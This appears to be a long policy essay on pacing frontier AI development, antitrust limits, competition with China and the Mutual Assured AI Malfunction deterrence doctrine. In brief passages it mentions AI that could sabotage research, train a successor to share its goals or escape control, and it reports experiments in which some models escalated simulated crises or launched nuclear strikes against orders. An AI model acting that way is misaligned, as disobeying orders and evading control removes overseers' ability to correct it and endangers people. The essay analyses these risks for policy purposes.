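1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
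3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. A qualified agency could extend this waiting period substantially.
5. **Pacing.** The government blocks the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

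The waiting period addresses a problem of degree, which is how much companies rely on AI to develop AI. They have used it for years to write code for filtering data and to make their chips work more efficiently, and Amodei sees no harm in that. At the other extreme, he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor, which then builds the next, without any human understanding the process. A compulsory wait gives people time to study each new model before it helps to make the next, without requiring regulators to decide which research tasks are harmless.

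Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance alone to shield companies from liability for harm. He also supports three bills aimed at China (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Anthropic took steps of its own at the same time. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

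The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group used a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The group assumed that the delay affected one pretraining run while other research continued, and it thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

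The three-day figure is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks on experiments and better algorithms, so the training run starts late but with a better design. But the figure measures only the delay to capabilities. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness, the benefit could be much larger than three extra days.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts recursive self-improvement. Lifland's group expects a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The group calls its assumptions for the longer wait generous because they apply the wait to every small improvement in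 a model, starting in January 2027. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

### How a government could set the pace

The AI Futures Project had published its own designs in August, a week after the petition. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four kinds of regulation and recommends starting with the simplest.

The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but have no chips left for training. They could still prepare data in advance and find more efficient ways to run their models, so the group sees this as a stopgap.

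A longer-lasting version might require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors inside the company would check these shares. The company would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, since it could otherwise disguise capabilities research as serving customers.

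Safety research presents a harder problem, because much of it also makes models more capable and a regulator could not easily separate the two. The group would make companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used the share to improve capabilities would then pay for all of the work and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies may keep their best models and methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore suggests allowing some secrets and starting with a share of about 5%, which would rise towards 25% if the results are good.

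Instead of dividing compute, the government could restrict which models may help with AI research. The group suggests allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier, a much stricter form of Amodei's waiting period. This postpones the point at which AI can sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The rule would have little effect unless recursive self-improvement turns out to be fast, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own progress would lose little by accepting it.

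The most ambitious design limits risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set limit. The group's example is 1% a month. Three companies that each ran this risk for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%. The group chose such a high limit because it put the risk at 75% if companies went at full speed, and thought the United States could reduce it only to about 40% while staying ahead of China. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

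In August the group thought a limit on risk would be the ideal system if a government could run it well. Restrictions on compute slow companies down most early on, when the models are still fairly weak, whereas a limit on risk would do so when the danger was greatest. It would also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient kind of AI. But estimates of risk rest on judgement, while everyone can see whether a company spent 70% of its compute on customers. Companies would press the assessors for favourable answers, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

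By December the group had decided that these weaknesses mattered more, at least for now, and preferred caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei's fifth principle is closer to the other approach, since someone would have to judge whether safety had kept up with capability. The caps look like the better starting point, because researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure the risk that a model will escape control.

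The group is confident that strict pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all favour immediate trials so that the government and the companies have some practice before they need it.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down, because the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to train smaller models or to release them later, a court might conclude that they were restricting supply, as a cartel does. Customers who sued and won could recover three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public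 safety.

Antitrust law allows each company to slow down alone, and sharing methods for testing models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a timetable. But limits on timing and quantity are what would slow the race. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition, named antitrust as one difficulty a coordinated slowdown would face.

Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by requiring every frontier company to observe a waiting period, so that none would need an agreement with its rivals. It could also grant an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The White House Accord is not a substitute for a legal requirement or an exemption, because a president's approval does not by itself protect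 companies that coordinate.

One good reason to keep some of the obstacle in place is that leading companies could use a safety agreement to shut out newcomers. *America First*, an essay in the newsletter MTS, warns that hurried rules could concentrate the market in a few firms and gives this as a reason to prepare the tools early. Public rules with published limits would be safer in this respect than private meetings among the largest companies.

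### Does pacing hand the lead to China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Anyone can download and modify these models. Leavy thinks Amodei's slowdown plan would damage America's chances in both contests. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. The plan, as Leavy reads it, requires someone to be able to withdraw a model that goes wrong, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

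This conflict is real, but it mostly concerns the most capable models. Limiting how fast the frontier advances would not stop American companies from releasing weaker open models to compete with Qwen, and Anthropic maintains that it has never called for a ban on open weights. If the United States paced its frontier, it could still win or lose the contest for users in poorer countries, depending on what its companies gave away.

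On superintelligence, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The project's proposed rules on compute would make this fairly easy, because companies would keep using their chips to serve customers and could switch them back to training. The American government would still need to know how close China was, and it might find out too late if Chinese developers had automated their research in secret.

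Racing carries a similar danger. American companies cannot yet protect their models from the spies of a major state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. This is a strong reply to Leavy, but only if security improves during the delay, because slowing training does not by itself protect against theft.

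Lifland makes the opposite objection. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. In his view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a coalition can do much of the safety work while it still leads, but if Lifland is right, pacing at home is useful mainly as preparation for an agreement with China.

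### Should companies set the pace?

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he is the wrong person to design limits on the pace of AI development. When Amodei published his plan, Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law that made every company adopt Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic less than its rivals. Karpf also expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they interfere with its business.

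Karpf's best argument is that the embedded evaluators would lack power and independence. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators invited by a company can't make it listen. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn much less will be tempted to apply for one, and those whom the industry pays equally well will depend on the people they are meant to judge. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse.

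The November principles address part of this. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and to let the government block a release, or even internal training, that poses an unacceptable risk. The principles would also keep companies liable for harm, which does not obviously serve Anthropic's interests either. But they do not remove the problem of who pays the evaluators. A regulator could reduce it by charging all frontier companies a fee and employing the evaluators itself, much as American bank regulators charge the banks they supervise.

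Some people in the industry share Karpf's view of who should decide. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the petition, wants democratic processes to determine the pace of progress. He would first require companies to tell the public more about what they are training and using internally, since voters and legislators cannot choose a pace without knowing the current one.

### How much voluntary steps bind

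Anthropic can reverse every measure it has taken so far. It could shorten the 14-day wait, resume general releases or ask its evaluators to leave. While it waits, its competitors can continue, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the July petition. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors, and the industry as a whole may hardly slow down.

Amodei relies on what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This mechanism is believable for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a safety report, but less convincing for a long delay, which may make a company fall behind. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it encourages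 others to race towards superintelligence as well as to behave responsibly.

Voluntary steps are more useful as practice. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly because it gives Anthropic practice, and a regulator could later copy whatever worked. For example, both Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule require evaluators to tell when a company is using a model for AI research, and trials would show whether they can.

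Only a government can make rules binding, and Trump has resisted calls for new ones. The states may be easier to persuade, since three of them already have frontier safety laws. The AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that state governments could enforce some of its proposals. Congress could prevent this by overriding state laws without passing an adequate federal one. Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to do so in 2025, when the proposal contained no federal rules.

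## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A slowdown inside the democratic coalition leaves China free to continue as fast as its chips allow. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a cruder method that would restrain both the United States and China. Each would keep the ability to wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects, and each would hold back because it expected the other to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who led the 2021 commission on AI. Alexandr Wang was at the time running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies.

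The argument for MAIM begins with a government whose rival is building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone may die. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, with weapons that cancel out other countries' nuclear arsenals. The government's survival is in danger either way, so it has reason to stop the project whichever outcome it fears more. MAIM therefore depends less than the entente on the first crux, whether misaligned AI or authoritarian dominance is the greater danger.

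The argument also requires that AI projects be easy to disrupt. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, and nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still damage it, and a rival could attack during construction. They conclude that states will sabotage any bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and that a state which foresees this has little reason to try. This deterrent works without a treaty as long as both sides understand the situation.

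In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country gets 4 by racing while its rival holds back and 3 if both hold back. If the rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded, a country that raced alone would spend its resources and gain nothing. Once the payoff from racing alone falls below 3, the best response to a rival that holds back is to hold back too. MAIM could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even for leaders who don't fear losing control of AI.

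Hendrycks and colleagues reject the Manhattan Project for AI that the congressional commission recommended in 2024. They argue that satellites could easily detect such a project, that many of the best researchers for it would be Chinese citizens, and that China would not wait for it to be finished. China would have just as little reason to wait while a democratic entente built up its lead.

### From espionage to open attack

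The strategy arranges possible responses on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

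A government would start with mild measures and escalate only if they failed. This gives the target several chances to back down and shows the attacker whether it needs to go further. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks partly so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither country will fortify its data centres. Each government would explain in advance which projects it would not tolerate and how it might respond, so that a rival would not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies would build large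 data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections, which would help them distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

The standoff is a way to gain time. Countries that wanted the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept more and more transparency, until they could rely on agreements instead of threats.

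### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence works only on those with something to lose, so the second part of the strategy is meant to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer. The chips could report which country they were in and shut down if someone smuggled them elsewhere. AI companies would protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and screen customers who asked for dangerous help.

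The third part, competitiveness, covers how a country can grow stronger without seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off its supply. They also recommend building more drones, admitting more foreign AI scientists and writing laws for AI agents.

Nonproliferation and deterrence place conflicting demands on AI companies' security. Companies need good security to keep their models from terrorists, but MAIM works only while a rival government can still get past it. Both aims are achievable if security is good enough to stop a criminal gang but too weak to stop a major intelligence service. Companies had roughly this level of security in 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that observers put them at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would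 withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. If companies used a slowdown to come close to level five, they would remove one of the conditions for MAIM.

### Does MAIM already exist?

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the situation that AI superpowers are already in, then devotes a chapter to how they should maintain it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, object that they cannot tell whether the claim is that states will sabotage one another or that they should. Delaney restated the MAIM argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a forecast of what great powers will do.

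A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that the paper could have been clearer. As this commenter explains it, the paper describes a situation in which states can already spy on and cripple one another's largest AI projects, and have a motive to do so. It recommends that they preserve this vulnerability as technology changes, for example by keeping their compute in a few large sites even when they no longer need to.

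But a vulnerable country is deterred only if its leaders change their plans because they expect an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore point out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. There is little public sign that they do. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" does not suggest that he expects China to bomb the winner's data centres. MAIM is best understood as a proposal, though the vulnerability it relies on is real.

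### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies its formula for the AI race, given earlier, to a nuclear first strike. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π, where π is now the probability of destroying the enemy's arsenal, I is the cost of the strike, and D is the loss if it fails.

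If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. If the chance is only 10%, the prize has to exceed 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of success very low, so no realistic prize is large enough.

A race to AGI has no equivalent of those submarines, according to the same paper, because the first country to control AGI would dominate the others before they could respond. Under MAIM, rivals therefore have to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their answer to MAIM's critics, and compare such prevention to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

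This answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and two of them are not essential to MAIM: that the victim knows who attacked, and that its own weapons survive. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. But MAIM still has four requirements. A government has to detect the threat in advance, both sides have to know where the red line is, the response has to work, and the conflict must not escalate further.

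### Seeing the threat

During the Cold War, satellites and radar could detect a missile launch within minutes, though not perfectly. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM relies too heavily on tracking compute, chips and data centres, which spies and satellites can count. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, but they leave few outward traces. The DeepSeek model of January 2025 surprised senior American officials because its developers had achieved so much with comparatively little hardware.

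False alarms and missed threats are both dangerous. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage then starts a needless conflict. In the opposite case, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone reacts. Since missing a real threat could be fatal, a frightened government may prefer to attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and has a reason to attack even earlier.

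The two countries also differ in how well they can monitor each other's AI progress. Arnold thinks China can penetrate American AI companies, whose security is lax, more easily than the United States can penetrate Chinese ones, which have close ties to the state. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps the United States track them, but they may keep their best work secret. Either government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

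Even perfect access to a company would not reveal how dangerous its next model will be. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *Refining MAIM* that developers themselves cannot predict how good a new model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, when developers refine it or give it better tools. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same predictions from stolen messages and satellite pictures.

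Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that the plan for obtaining them is circular. A government would threaten to sabotage dangerous projects unless its rival allowed inspections, but it would need the inspections to know which projects were dangerous. It could avoid this problem by threatening ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

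Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence. They expect governments to spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, because that is the job of intelligence agencies and military cyber units. MAIM, they argue, would add discussions and inspections that reduce the chance of a mistake. They are right that the uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a government that had publicly committed to sabotage would find it harder to wait for better evidence. The doctrine could therefore make each false alarm more dangerous unless the inspections came early.

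Arnold sees espionage as another path by which a crisis could escalate, because a spy who can monitor a model can often steal it. The defender of MAIM quoted earlier regards theft as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If China had a copy of the best American model, it would have less reason to fear that model and less reason to attack. But the theft would also give a dangerous system to a second set of developers, who might be less careful with it.

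### Agreeing on the red line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because, if the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps, no single step seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks proposes drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs that do AI research with no human involvement. He and his colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion", the fully automated form of recursive self-improvement. They chose it because it is the most likely way for a country to turn a small lead into a decisive one, and they think it is also where developers are most likely to lose control.

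Abecassis thinks this line is far too late. Permitted work, such as developing AI that writes software, would be so close to a decisive weapon that a rival would have almost no time to react. An earlier line based on particular abilities is hard to draw because AI tends to improve at many things at once, and a model that programs better than its predecessors will probably be better at AI research too. He suggests drawing the line at something visible, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. This would delay many of AI's benefits.

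Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Laws also rely on deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could start with a loose definition and refine it through regular talks. If the talks failed, a minor act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that some definitions, such as that of "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

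The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly helpful, because a state that shuts down a power grid does so deliberately and knows that the act is serious. An AI company might cross a vague red line without anyone deciding to, because its latest model needed less human help than the one before. This has become more likely as AI has taken on more of the research. People still direct that research, so the companies remain on the permitted side of Hendrycks's line, but a worried observer in Beijing could reasonably think that they are about to cross it.

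The red line would bind American companies too. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most frontier companies plan for AI to take over AI research. If Washington accepted MAIM, it would have to stop them or expect China to try. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that Washington would make such a concession, because opponents would describe it as weakness in the face of blackmail.

### When the threat comes too late

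MAIM works only if a rival can stop a project that has crossed the red line before its developers reach a decisive system. In that time, the rival must discover what has happened, decide what to do and carry out the attack. If the developers know the rival would take longer, its threat gives them no reason to hold back.

Suppose going from a tolerated system to a decisive one would take 40 months at an ordinary pace of research. The rival needs three months to detect the project, one to decide and one to act, so at that pace it has 35 months to spare.

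Recursive self-improvement shortens the step. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. They suppose this might speed up progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of research into a year. At that pace, the developer would finish the 40-month step in four months, a month before the rival was ready to act.

Dispersed compute slows the rival's response. If the developer spread its work over many smaller sites, the rival might need six months to detect the project, a month to decide what to do, and two months to attack, for a total of nine months.

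| Speed of research | Time to a decisive system | Rival responds in 5 months (one large site) | Rival responds in 9 months (many sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 months | 35 months to spare | 31 months to spare |
| 5 times faster | 8 months | 3 months to spare | 1 month too late |
| 10 times faster | 4 months | 1 month too late | 5 months too late |

In general, the threat can work only if the response time is shorter than the ordinary length of the step divided by the speed-up. In this example, MAIM fails at any speed-up above eight if the project occupies one large site, and above about four and a half if it occupies many. Dispersal slows the developer because distant sites exchange data slowly. But even if it reduced a tenfold speed-up to sevenfold, the developer would finish the step in less than six months, and the rival would still need nine to respond.

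An earlier red line gives the rival more time. If the step were twice as long, a tenfold speed-up would leave eight months, enough for a five-month response but not a nine-month one. Abecassis's proposal to restrict chips or large data centres has this advantage, because compute in those quantities takes a long time to build and a rival can watch the construction.

The experts disagree most about the speed of the final step, from fully automated research to superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it may be too fast for a rival to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" over minutes, hours or days. The acceleration that Amodei described in 2026 has taken months, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's view better, but this is limited evidence because people still took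 part in the research. The table also shows that even a recursion lasting several months could be too quick for governments that take several months to respond.

### Making the sabotage work

Sabotage may only delay an AI project, whereas a nuclear missile that reaches its target will destroy it. Developers watch a model's training closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to an earlier version if they notice damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. He has taken part in exercises in which players acting as the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but he had yet to see them stop AI development.

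Deterrence by denial persuades a country that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the consequences would outweigh the benefits even if the project succeeded. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on denial, which is usually less provocative. But a country may accept a high chance of failure if success could bring permanent dominance.

For example, suppose that an undisturbed project is worth 100 to a government and costs 5. The threat of sabotage makes the project a bad investment only if the sabotage has more than a 95% chance of stopping it. If the rival would also inflict a punishment of 45, whether or not the sabotage worked, a chance above 50% would be enough. Punishment thus makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it widens the conflict.

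The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or continues and suffers an attack. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the country might as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to continue. Such a government would have to spend money and effort on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their harshest threats for an intelligence recursion. If it fortified its sites and refused all talks, other countries would know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also think AI hardware supply chains are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

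This is a good answer to the claim that sabotage must stop a project completely. In the timing example, where a tenfold speed-up leaves the rival one month short, covert sabotage that set the project back by two months would give the rival time for a stronger response. But under this reply, MAIM would no longer assure that bids for dominance malfunction, only that they take longer and cost more.

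The outlook for MAIM also worsens over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, and that developers are learning to train models across several sites. Developers may eventually be able to surpass today's most capable models without a large data centre that a rival could attack. AI agents that find and fix security flaws might also make the remaining projects much harder to hack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could slow progress for a while, which might be valuable, but could not stop it permanently.

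### Keeping the conflict limited

Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might be able to deter China from sabotaging its AI projects. Its 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would still allow for an American victory.

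Rendall and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on the dangers of racing, also find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over something as apparently harmless as a computer program in training. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But governments have risked war before when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself explosively. The threat of attack might then become credible only when, according to the timing example, it is most likely to be too late.

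Countries could also lose the milder forms of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies became very good at stopping spies and hackers, only missiles would remain. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model at a site would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power. Better defences would normally make both countries safer, but under MAIM they could make the first act of sabotage far more violent.

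Short warning times might tempt governments to let AI choose the response. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two experiments that give reasons for caution. In the first, researchers asked five language models to act as national leaders in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate. In the second, which tested 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Both experiments used simulations and models older than today's, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform. But a government would have no proven way to check that a model would behave better in a real crisis, or to convince its rival that it would.

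Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with critics about what causes escalation. They think superintelligence itself creates the danger, because no government could trust a rival's promise to use it peacefully. Rehman and his colleagues call sabotage threats "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say the phrase better describes an attempt to dominate everyone else. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder lets governments show concern early, and that without one, frightened governments would act suddenly and perhaps violently. People now regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

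MAIM should be judged against an unrestrained race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue also increases the risk of nuclear war. They cannot say which would increase it more. The answer probably depends on how far governments have prepared. MAIM could well be safer than an unrestrained race if they had agreed on an escalation ladder, built their data centres away from cities and allowed some inspections, but if they had only threatened each other, it would add new reasons for war to the existing ones. MAIM's safety therefore depends mostly on these supporting measures, which require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

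### Resilience instead of vulnerability

RAND researchers draw different lessons from the Cold War. Frelinger and Karl Mueller's 2026 strategy for riding out the arrival of AGI seeks to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Mueller and Mazarr also wrote, with Rehman, the critique that Hendrycks and Khoja answered.

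Resilience and MAIM require opposite policies for data centres. Under MAIM, countries leave them exposed so that nobody can safely bid for dominance. A country that follows the resilience strategy protects its AI industry so that an attack would achieve little. Both policies have a precedent in the Cold War, when the nuclear powers left their cities open to attack but protected their missiles. The choice between them depends on whether a country could survive a rival's lead in AI. If it could, protecting data centres would reduce the pressure to strike first, but if it could not, protecting them would help the leader achieve dominance.

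Fujimoto and Benz treat MAIM as a form of arms control for military AI. They doubt that governments are ready for it because private companies develop most AI, software leaves less to inspect than warheads do, and the technology may change before diplomats finish negotiating. Political conditions have also worsened because New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

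### Extending MAIM to more states

Most of the debate assumes that only the United States and China are involved, but other countries would have the same reason to fear a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry. If Russia could neither steal the leading models nor disrupt their development, it might prefer war to domination by whoever won the race. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that danger.

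One way to include more countries would be to put most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites run by an international organisation. The organisation could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to the chips, and every member state would keep its own means to monitor the sites and intervene. France, Britain and other countries that are behind in AI have less to lose than the United States or China from limits on frontier development, and more to fear if either of those two wins the race. They could begin by forming a coalition open to all countries and announcing in advance what kinds of AI development they would not tolerate.

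This would solve some of the problems described above. Governments would know where to look, developers could not easily disperse their compute, and no single country would own the resulting system. But each additional state able to halt a project is another that might misread the evidence. If each state had a 5% chance of launching a mistaken attack in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 10% with two states and 40% with ten. The organisation's own powers would have to make individual attacks very rare. The organisation would also need the United States and China to hand over most of their best chips, and a threat from weaker countries is unlikely to persuade them while each still hopes to win.

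## Racing on capabilities while cooperating on safety

MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will push governments to share warnings and allow inspections. Some kinds of sharing may not need a threat. The United States and China could keep competing to build the best AI while exchanging knowledge about how to stop it from harming them both, without either having to slow down or trust the other's intentions.

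Each country benefits when the other's developers are careful, because both lose 20 points if there is a catastrophe in the assurance game described earlier. If sharing a safety method lowered the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, it would be worth 0.4 points to each country, whoever invented the method. In general, a country gains from sharing if r × D is greater than c, where r is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, D is the country's loss from one, and c is the competitive advantage it gives away. The strategy depends on finding knowledge for which r is large and c is small.

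### Hotlines and nuclear locks

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year, the two governments set up a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both agreements made it less likely that a mistake would start a war, though neither removed any warheads.

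The United States also let the Soviet Union learn how to secure nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the Americans began fitting their warheads with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech in 1962. He did so partly so that the Soviet government would hear about it, because a Soviet warhead in the hands of a rogue officer would have threatened Americans too.

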